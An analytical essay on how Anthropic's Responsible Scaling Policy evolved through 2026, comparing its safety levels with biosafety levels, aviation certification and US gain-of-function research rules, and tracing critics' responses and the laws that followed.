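Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort. One commenter on his post doubted that it achieved much. The commenter, who admitted to having thought about the question for only about five hours, estimated that anyone could jailbreak any model in about 10 hours, a small fraction of the time needed to build a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programs combined. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that the company had blocked multiple accounts. This shows that Anthropic catches some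 people who try to misuse its models, but not how many it misses.

Karnofsky calls the policy's effect on computer security mixed. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a very large file such as a model slow to steal. But he worries that the focus on model theft drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company more generally. Employees also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop a skilled employee with authorized access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met even without the limits on outgoing data.

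### The gap between safe and dangerous

The people who designed these policies expected a threshold to show companies when to add safeguards and to alert governments that AI had become dangerous. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that one threshold could do both.

By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the tests of biological knowledge that it could run quickly, so it could not argue strongly that they were safe. But passing a written test does not prove that a model would help a novice make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to test this, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are released before the trials finish. Karnofsky wrote that nine months after activating ASL-3, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

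A company in this gap can justify precautions to itself but cannot easily persuade anyone else to take them. Karnofsky expects AI developers to stay in this gap for a long time. He thought that if Anthropic had stopped work to raise the alarm, it would have looked deluded and encouraged its competitors.

The evidence on biology has since become stronger. In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. This finding came more than a year after Anthropic introduced the safeguards for that threshold. Anthropic was less sure about the next threshold, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, and judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short.

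### Why ASL-4 set the wrong incentives

Karnofsky thinks that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and that ASL-4 was not achievable. People generally understood ASL-4 to mean protecting models from state-backed hackers, and perhaps also making the safeguards hold against those hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then except to pause AI development, potentially for years, or to restrict the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

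Work on ASL-3 therefore stopped being urgent. Teams could spend their effort on approaches that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline never came.

The rule also put pressure on the people assessing risk. If they declared that a model had crossed the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 threshold, Anthropic would have to pause or slow down, which would badly hurt the company and, in Karnofsky's view, bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable decisions, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

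University biology departments have the same conflict, since a researcher who wants to run an experiment is tempted to call it safe. Biosafety handles this by leaving the decision to committee members who have no stake in the project. Karnofsky's solution was to remove the consequence, so that people could describe a risk honestly without shutting down their own company. NIH's plan to make reporting near misses mostly penalty-free is a partial precedent, but NIH would keep its power to refuse permission and withdraw funding.

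### February 2026: arguments instead of tiers

Anthropic was already moving away from tiers before it rewrote the policy. On February 10, 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that ruling this out now depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like." It therefore published the kind of sabotage risk report the policy would have required if the model had crossed it.

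Version 3.0 followed on February 24. Anthropic kept "ASL-3" as a name for protections already in place but dropped the levels planned for future models, because it had found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid." It instead recommended that every frontier developer make a strong argument that the risk from its models is contained. The policy lists the dangers the argument must address and suggests likely precautions, but leaves the choice of precautions to the developer.

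Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 contains an example of such an argument. Its section on models that might work against their developers rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that harm from their known faults is likely to be small, and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. A critic can dispute each claim separately, which is harder to do with a label such as "ASL-3." But only an expert can judge whether the claims together make a sound argument, while almost anyone can check whether a laboratory has an airlock.

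Biosafety also relies on written arguments, because its core is the risk assessment rather than the numbered level. Replacing tiers with arguments therefore departed more from the popular picture of biosafety than from its practice. But a university biosafety committee makes its own assessment and can refuse permission, whereas at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose. Anthropic acknowledged that developers may differ greatly over what counts as a good argument, and wrote that third parties should ideally judge the arguments.

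The rewrite also removed what many people had taken for a promise to pause. In version 2.2, Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It now wrote that it could not follow its recommendations for the industry unilaterally, because if a careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. One company might also be unable to reach the higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had considered defining ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

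Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two narrower cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it needs to catch up with the precautions of competitors that can all show their risks are contained. Karnofsky thought these commitments signalled good intentions but would have little effect either way.

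### After version 3.0

Anthropic made four smaller revisions by July 2026. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, a modest step toward outside checking. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, effective July 8, required Anthropic to disclose when it cut material from the public version of a risk report. It also required Anthropic to share the full version with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff with regular clearance as before.

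Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found that, as of November 12, the policy page had no entry later than the August risk report.

Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also redefined the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize." A company now crosses it if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI, and the trend is likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if the usual gain were ninefold a year, it would have to reach about 81-fold. Biosafety has no comparable threshold, because a pathogen does not help scientists develop the next one.

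On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold. Zinner explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

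Under the revised policy, Anthropic does not have to stop when a model meets the threshold. It must get an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and omits important evidence. It also plans to monitor its own AI development more closely and do more ambitious security research. On November 30, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry had to slow down. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Parekh (2026) notes in a newsletter post, *AI*, that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

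The delay is evidence that a company can slow down without having promised to, though Anthropic alone set its terms. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered 14 days far too short.

### Did the tiers fail because of the hazard or the lack of an enforcer?

One explanation for these changes is that AI hazards are too unlike listed pathogens for fixed tiers to work. The other is that no outside body held Anthropic to the tiers, so it could revise whatever became inconvenient.

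The difference in hazards explains most of the technical changes. Anthropic replaced its fixed tests because they became outdated, separated its thresholds because the dangers did not increase together, and dropped the lists of future controls because nobody knew what they should include. An outside regulator would have faced the same problems. METR saw extensive private data and still could not say for certain whether Anthropic had crossed its research threshold.

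The lack of an enforcer better explains the changes that weakened Anthropic's commitments. When the company missed a test deadline, it extended it. It dropped its promise to define the next level shortly before that promise would have applied, and it narrowed the security standard in the month the standard took effect. Each change had a reasonable justification, and an independent body might have agreed to all of them. But Anthropic needed approval only from its own board, while a university may need NIH's approval to lower a containment level.

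Uncertainty about the hazard only partly explains why Anthropic dropped the pause, since Anthropic was also uncertain in May 2025 and took the precautions anyway. ASL-3 was practical and ASL-4 was not, mainly because competitors would have kept going. An inspector with power over Anthropic alone would not have solved that problem, and might have made it worse if Anthropic's fears about less careful rivals were justified. The select-agent program avoids the problem by applying to every American laboratory that holds a listed organism. An AI regulator would need similarly broad authority over frontier developers, including some way of dealing with those in other countries. It would also have to judge safety arguments on incomplete evidence, because its authority would not make the tests more accurate.

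## Did the biosafety comparison make voluntary rules look stronger than they were?

Because no outside body could hold Anthropic to its AI Safety Levels, any trust that the levels gained from sounding like biosafety was borrowed legitimacy. Several critics have made parts of this charge. Put together, it has three premises:

1. People trust biosafety because outsiders set the rules, check that laboratories follow them, and can stop the work.
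2. Anthropic copied the numbered levels without giving outsiders those powers.
3. People trusted Anthropic's policy as though outsiders had those powers, at least partly because of the comparison.

The commenter who had worked in BSL-3 laboratories came closest to making the whole argument in 2023, warning that policymakers could use voluntary commitments to appear to have dealt with the risk.

### How much outsiders control biosafety

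Anthropic's defenders can reply that biosafety is also partly voluntary, since the CDC describes its manual as advisory and a private company working with unlisted organisms may have almost no outside oversight.

The manual is advisory, but grant conditions often make it binding, much as a model building code becomes binding when a city adopts it. Federal inspectors can also stop work on listed organisms. Premise 1 is true of the laboratories that people probably picture when they hear "biosafety," such as those that keep Ebola virus, but much less true of the rest.

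### What outsiders could do under Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic wrote in September 2023 that its procedures would ensure "verifiable compliance." Outsiders had few ways to verify compliance, because the policy left most of the checking to an Anthropic employee and suggested outside audits of the company's safety measures only for ASL-4.

*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared the policy with guidance that the British government published in October 2023. The guidance listed 27 good practices for developers whose models were becoming more capable. The researchers, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, each picked six practices that they thought any such policy would fail without. They kept those that at least half of them had picked and merged two similar ones, which left seven.

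Anthropic did well on several of these, including preparing for a pause and promising results as well as procedures. Anderson-Samways and colleagues called the policy a "commendable first step" and wanted other companies to copy these parts.

Most of the weaknesses were in outside oversight. Anthropic had promised to consult governments only if it wanted to loosen its own rules in an emergency, and had not promised to tell them when a model crossed a threshold. Outside experts would help design some of the tests, but the results did not need outside confirmation until ASL-4. The researchers wanted outside checks to begin at ASL-3, because Anthropic defined that level as a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse.

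So premise 2 is largely true of the 2023 policy. Neither Anthropic's outside advisers nor its Long-Term Benefit Trust could veto a training run the way a university biosafety committee can veto an experiment.

### Thresholds without numbers

Anderson-Samways and colleagues also objected that thresholds used phrases such as "substantially increase" the risk, so experts could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed them. Other industries sometimes use numerical limits. In a survey of these limits, the highest annual risk regulators would accept of an accident killing at least 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion. The loosest limit came from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which later made it ten times stricter. The strictest was a Czech rule for hazardous facilities.

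Anthropic's tentative threshold for ASL-4 was that AI had become the main source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. The researchers took this to mean that the risk from AI would at least equal the risk from all other sources. One estimate put the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster on that scale, without AI, at above 1 in 100. On that reading, Anthropic's strictest precautions might not apply until AI added a risk about 100 times the loosest limit in the survey. The threshold would also depend on the risk from other sources. If that risk rose to 10% a year, the risk from AI would have to reach 10% too, and if it fell, a model could cross the threshold without changing.

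Campos (2023), in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, made a broader version of this criticism. Campos, who had been working on AI standards, compared these policies with the international standard for risk management, under which an organization should decide how much risk is acceptable before judging whether its precautions are good enough. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one chance in 10 or one in 1,000, and that nobody could hold the company to the word, because if a model did survive on its own, Anthropic could say it had been unlucky.

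Campos also objected that the policies had no systematic method for finding risks nobody had thought of. Campos called METR's exception for developers with more reckless rivals a "white knight clause" and thought it destroyed the commitment, because every AI company can tell itself that its rivals are worse. Anthropic had included only a weaker form of the clause.

These are good criticisms of the policy, but the demand for numbers doesn't support the charge about biosafety. CDC's manual sets no maximum probability of an outbreak for BSL-3 and relies on people's judgment, much as Anthropic's policy did, so a company that copied biosafety faithfully would still have no numerical limit. Campos's example of an industry that sets such limits properly was nuclear power, where American regulators require the estimated chance of damage to a reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year.

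Campos thought the policies looked stronger than they were, but blamed the name "responsible scaling" rather than the biosafety comparison. The name suggested that scaling would continue and that someone had established it was responsible. Campos proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead, with a statement at the top of each policy that nobody could show the commitments were sufficient and that governments should not adopt them as law. Without these changes, Campos expected companies to promote a weak version and policymakers to accept it because they couldn't tell it from an ambitious one.

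One reader replied that everybody already agreed the policies were insufficient, and that the real question was whether enacting them would make better rules easier or harder to pass later. The reader thought it would make them easier, because legislators would keep returning to AI as its economic importance grew.

### Who was misled, and by what?

Premise 3 is the hardest to support because it is hard to find clear cases of an official or a journalist citing the biosafety model without mentioning that the policy was voluntary. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, comes fairly close. It gives dates on which the policy was "proposed" and "enacted," as if it were a bill, and says that the policy "requires" ASL-2 standards for current models. But a notice on the same page explains that a private company enacted the policy, and the entry's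 summary uses the language of legislation more than that of biosafety.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's framework was "modeled after" the biosafety levels, dropping the qualifier "loosely," and praised it as a clever approach that borrowed from a high-risk field. This is the best example of the comparison counting in the framework's favor. But it didn't stop them from noticing the missing outside checks, which they went on to list.

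The British officials weren't obviously misled either. In guidance published a month after Anthropic's policy, they asked companies to let outsiders verify compliance and to tell governments when a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy mostly lacked both provisions. But the guidance was also voluntary, so it doesn't remove the worry that governments would look active without requiring anything.

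Some people did trust Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy more than it deserved, and their reasons came out after February 2026, when the company dropped its commitment to pause. Mowshowitz (2026) collected many of their reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. When someone complained in 2023 that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it.

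After the change, Hubinger maintained that this had been a statement about where the lines were, not a promise that they would never move. Habryka and Mowshowitz were unconvinced. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, including in career decisions.

These people seem to have believed that Anthropic would pause voluntarily because the company and its staff had said so, not that an inspector would make it pause. If anything misled them, it was the word "commitment." The October 2024 version of the policy opened by describing it as "a public commitment," and Anthropic would have earned the same trust with those words even if it hadn't named its levels after biosafety levels.

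The biosafety name might still have had a smaller effect on people who never read the policy. A survey could test this by showing people the same policy with and without the comparison and asking who they think enforces it, but nobody seems to have run one. There is good evidence that the voluntary rules looked stronger than they were, but very little that the biosafety comparison was the reason.

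### What Anthropic disclosed

From the start, Anthropic wrote that it had modeled its levels "loosely" on biosafety, using the word in the 2023 policy, the public announcement and the statement for the British government. This counts against any claim that the company meant to deceive people, but the word was a weak warning because readers couldn't learn from it which parts of biosafety were missing. The only difference Anthropic explained in the policy was that nobody had yet built the systems its higher levels were for. It didn't add that biosafety has outside enforcers and its own system had none, though readers could have inferred this from the list of who approved what on the tenth page.

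Anthropic had also published an escape clause. The first version covered only an extreme emergency, such as one involving a reckless rogue state. The second, much wider version said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI concluded that the clause had made all the old commitments conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, while the "public commitment" was in the opening sentence. They thought Anthropic had given the impression that the pause was binding and had failed to correct it.

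Some of the people who developed or promoted these policies were more careful to say that voluntary versions weren't enough. Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop the idea on which Anthropic based its policy, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, though they could create urgency about safeguards and make a pause more likely. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, presented such policies as a necessary first step and wanted governments to enact them.

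### GovAI's verdict on version 3.0

Williams and Freund at first disliked the February 2026 revision but came to like it more. They thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing one without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. A report that admitted the risk was too high but gave reasons for going ahead would not get the same reaction. They were less worried than some other critics, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

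They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and actually stop, and fall behind its competitors. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought an honest statement was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

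They also valued Anthropic's additions. Its new risk reports cover some models it uses only internally and explain why the company decided to proceed. No other frontier developer did this in a structured way. An outside party would check each year whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures.

Checking the procedures is very different from checking the risk, though. Version 3.0 required independent review of a risk report only if it covered a very capable model and Anthropic had removed a lot from it. In every other case, Williams and Freund wrote, the company would be "grading its own homework." Anthropic answered that no well-established organizations existed to do the reviews. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help create some by promising to work with them. METR's review of one section of the August 2026 risk report shows that outsiders can do at least part of such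 a review, but METR can't make Anthropic act on its findings.

Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would treat the revision as permission to weaken their own policies without becoming more open. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that something like this was happening, though Anthropic's example may not have been the cause. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further.

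### The criticism of November 2026

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized a public statement against Anthropic just before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges." The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the target of the criticism as a gap between the company's image and conduct.

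According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the organizers accused Anthropic of warning about AI that builds better AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about the pause is accurate, but it is unfair to say that Anthropic made the February revision "quietly". The company published a new policy and a log of the changes, and Holden Karnofsky wrote a long public defense. Mowshowitz, who was angry about the broken promises, thanked the company for announcing the change in advance. "Quietly" better describes the May 2025 revision, in which Anthropic narrowed its security standard by changing a footnote.

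The statement describes a company that gained trust from looking safe, which is borrowed legitimacy in a broad sense, but it doesn't mention biosafety. By late 2026, the trust in dispute came from Anthropic's reputation as the careful company, and the biosafety levels had become a minor part of that reputation.

The episode also tests a possible defense of voluntary rules, that fear for its reputation can hold a company to its promises as an inspector would. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes mounting criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally. The prospect of losing some of its reputation for safety hadn't stopped Anthropic from ending the pause. The loss didn't keep investors away either. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety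 concerns*, reports that the company's share sale raised $81 billion, the most on record.

### How company policies became law

The best reply to this charge is that the voluntary policies led to binding rules. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on those frameworks. Biosafety developed similarly. Scientists drafted containment levels in 1975, and NIH later made compliance a condition of its grants.

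California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The table compares the law with Anthropic's original policy and with the legislation the company proposed in June 2026.

| | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety framework | Anthropic | The developer | The developer, covering four risks named in the law |
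| Who assesses the risk | Anthropic, with advice from outside experts | The developer, which must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | The developer and at least one independent evaluator |
| Who hears about serious incidents | Other AI companies, from ASL-3 upward | The state, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A government agency, within 15 days |
| Penalty for a breach | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines that grow with repeated violations and with revenue |
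| Who can block a release | Anthropic | The developer | Several options, including an agency acting through the courts |

California's law also protects employees who report dangers, and it requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice explains how to comply. The code goes further than the American laws on outside checking, because companies that sign it agree to use independent evaluators in most cases. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

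These laws fill part of the gap in premise 2. If Anthropic breaks a framework that SB 53 requires, California's attorney general can sue. But the company still writes the framework, and so decides most of what the state can enforce. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. In biosafety, CDC and NIH write the standards that laboratories have to meet.

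### Why Amodei turned to cars, aircraft and drugs

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws requiring only openness were no longer enough. Anthropic had supported such laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's own policy had shown what could go wrong with a fixed list of requirements. Items that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest dangers weren't on the list. A company can correct its own policy fairly easily, but a legislature may take years to correct a law.

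By 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, and that the best comparison was to "cars, airplanes, or drugs," which are valuable products that can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

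Comparing AI to aircraft supports a different rule from the one that biosafety levels supported. A biosafety level tells people how to work with something dangerous that is supposed to stay inside the building. A more dangerous organism requires stricter containment, but the work goes on. Aircraft are built to carry the public, so the regulator has to decide whether a design is safe enough to leave the factory, and can ground it later if it proves unsafe.

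AI developers both store models that thieves might steal and sell access to most of them. Anthropic's levels covered the sale under "deployment measures," but biosafety had no precedent for that half of the policy. FAA certification is a precedent for it, and that comparison also makes it hard to leave out the outside regulator. A company can announce that it has adopted BSL-3 precautions when it has only bought the equipment, but an FAA certificate has to come from the FAA.

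The aviation comparison has weaknesses too. Regulators know a great deal about how aircraft fail and can test for it, but a model's possible harms are so uncertain that Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about an FDA for AI apply here as well. Grounding works for a model that stays on a company's own computers, but nobody can recall one that people have downloaded. Outside inspection can also fail. Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommended aviation's layers of checking as an example to AI companies, but added that those layers had failed before a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane.

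The proposed rule may also be weaker than the comparison suggests. In the United States, a new airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with Amodei's essay, states that "self-assessment is not enough" and would require an evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models, and publish its disagreements. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random to stop companies from choosing a lenient one.

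Anthropic offered legislators several options for blocking a release. The strongest would let an agency forbid further releases until a company had corrected a violation. One optional limit would prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. It could step in only if the company had skipped a required step, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the company's or evaluator's report had found a significant risk of catastrophe. There are good reasons to limit a regulator's power over a technology this important, and Anthropic was open about the choice. But the FAA would be much weaker if it had to accept the findings of the manufacturer and its reviewer. If legislators chose that limit and described the law as aviation safety for AI, they would be using aviation's reputation to make the law look stronger than it was.

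Reactions to the June proposal were mixed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that it went far beyond anything being seriously considered in Washington, and predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* (2026) called the obligations on developers "not ambitious." Williams and Freund had argued in March that if Anthropic couldn't act safely alone, its own reasoning implied that it should push harder for regulation. The proposal does at least push harder.

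An aircraft is mostly harmless until someone flies it, so comparing AI to aircraft helps little with dangers before release, such as theft of the model. Amodei acknowledged something like this in June, when he wrote that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes. Governments control nuclear materials from the moment anyone has them, as the select-agent program does with anthrax.

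By November he had moved somewhat in that direction. Ortutay reports that he called for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reached certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic had set itself the same rule in 2023 and dropped it in February, but under his proposal a government would enforce it. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. A university's biological safety officer has that kind of access but works for the university.

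## Gain-of-function research as a precedent for restricting AI

By late 2026 Amodei wanted governments to be able to block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release. The closest biological precedent is the long American effort to stop certain gain-of-function experiments before they produce a dangerous pathogen. Flu researchers paused some of this work themselves in 2012, and the US government has since paused, reviewed and finally banned federal funding for parts of it. People can use this history to argue for or against restricting AI.

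### A term with two meanings

In the broad sense, gain-of-function research is ordinary biology. In a Q&A for scientists, the U.S. Government (2014) defined it as any modification of a biological agent that gives it "new or enhanced activity." That includes making a tuberculosis bacterium glow and adapting a flu virus to infect mice for drug tests. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, estimated that scientists published about 7,000 papers between 2000 and mid-2022 in which they gave a pathogen new abilities or took some away. In 29% of these papers they did both, and about 24% concerned vaccines.

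In the narrow sense, gain-of-function research means experiments that might start a pandemic. In 2016 a federal advisory board used the phrase "gain-of-function research of concern" for work that could produce a pathogen able to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. Other federal rules used categories with different boundaries. Schuerger and colleagues concluded that researchers had trouble telling whether the rules covered their work.

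The definition of gain-of-function research became the main dispute because it determines whose work stops. A virologist who hears "ban gain-of-function research" may think of mouse experiments and vaccines, while the speaker is thinking of an airborne bird flu.

Careful drafting solves only part of the problem, as The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* explains. A list of dangerous pathogens leaves out mild ones that an experiment could make dangerous. A rule about the technique leaves out other risky work, since a virus that scientists are trying to weaken can still escape. A rule about researchers' intentions leaves out experiments that turn out to be dangerous unexpectedly. In the early 2000s, for example, two Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for mice altered the mousepox virus and accidentally produced a more lethal strain.

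### From bird flu to a funding ban

In 2011, laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands revealed that they were altering H5N1 bird flu so it could spread between mammals. The natural virus rarely infected people but killed about half of those known to have caught it. Both teams had NIH support, and both got the virus to spread between ferrets through the air. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, first recommended that the journals leave out the exact mutations. It then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile, researchers had voluntarily halted this work for about a year. They resumed in January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

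The government restricted gain-of-function research in 2014 after accidents unrelated to it. Workers at a CDC laboratory may have inhaled anthrax because of poor safety practices, a CDC shipment contained H5N1 by mistake, and forgotten smallpox samples turned up at NIH. On October 17, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS, or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. Officials asked everyone else doing such work to stop voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research urgently necessary for public health or national security.

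NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause stopped 21, and NIH later made exceptions for ten of them. Officials had expected to write a new policy in less than a year, but they took more than three years.

NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause that December, when a new review framework replaced it. The framework covered any pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, gave the example of an Ebola virus that could spread through the air, according to a news report that Infowarrior reposted as *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*. A funding agency had to send such proposals to a review committee but kept the final decision. The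 New Atlantis found no sign that the process led to any outright rejections. Two older projects resumed, and a third was approved with changes, but its funding then went to a different approach.

COVID-19 made the specialist dispute over gain-of-function research political, because some people suspected that the virus had come from such research in Wuhan. In May 2024 the Biden White House issued rules that would send more studies to special review, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that they were narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he gave the policy an A minus because it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance.

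The 2024 rules were due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded research that could be "dangerous gain-of-function" work and called for another policy. Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines passed without one. The U.S. Government published the new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), in July 2026. The table compares it with the two earlier rules that governed funding decisions longest.

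| Rule | Organisms covered | Results covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | More severe disease, or easier spread through the air, in mammals | No new federal funding |
| 2017 framework | Any pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Greater ability to spread among people or harm them | Extra review before funding |
| 2026 policy | Any microbe or biological toxin that can cause harm | Seven results, including easier spread, new hosts, drug resistance, and the revival of an extinct pathogen | No federal funding if the work could seriously harm society; independent review of borderline projects |

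A scientist or institution that breaks the 2026 policy can lose federal money for life-science research for up to five years. The policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the new review body are in place.

### Has society "hit pause" before?

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) states that "society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects." A footnote gives four examples: human cloning, heritable changes to human DNA, gain-of-function research, and eugenics.

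The word "pause" is accurate for gain-of-function research, since the US government used it for its own 2014 policy. The rest of the claim is too broad. The pause had ended more than five years before the letter appeared, and it had applied only to new US federal funding for some experiments on three kinds of virus. Most gain-of-function research, in the broad sense of the term, had continued throughout.

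Officials applied neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework to an EcoHealth Alliance project on coronaviruses, which was among the work that later alarmed critics most. EcoHealth, a nonprofit with a federal grant, passed some of its funding to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Ralph Baric, one of the project's lead researchers, suggested that the rules were not applied because the virus had already adapted to human cells, so the experiments did not count as giving it a new function. Nobody has established that the project had any part in causing the pandemic.

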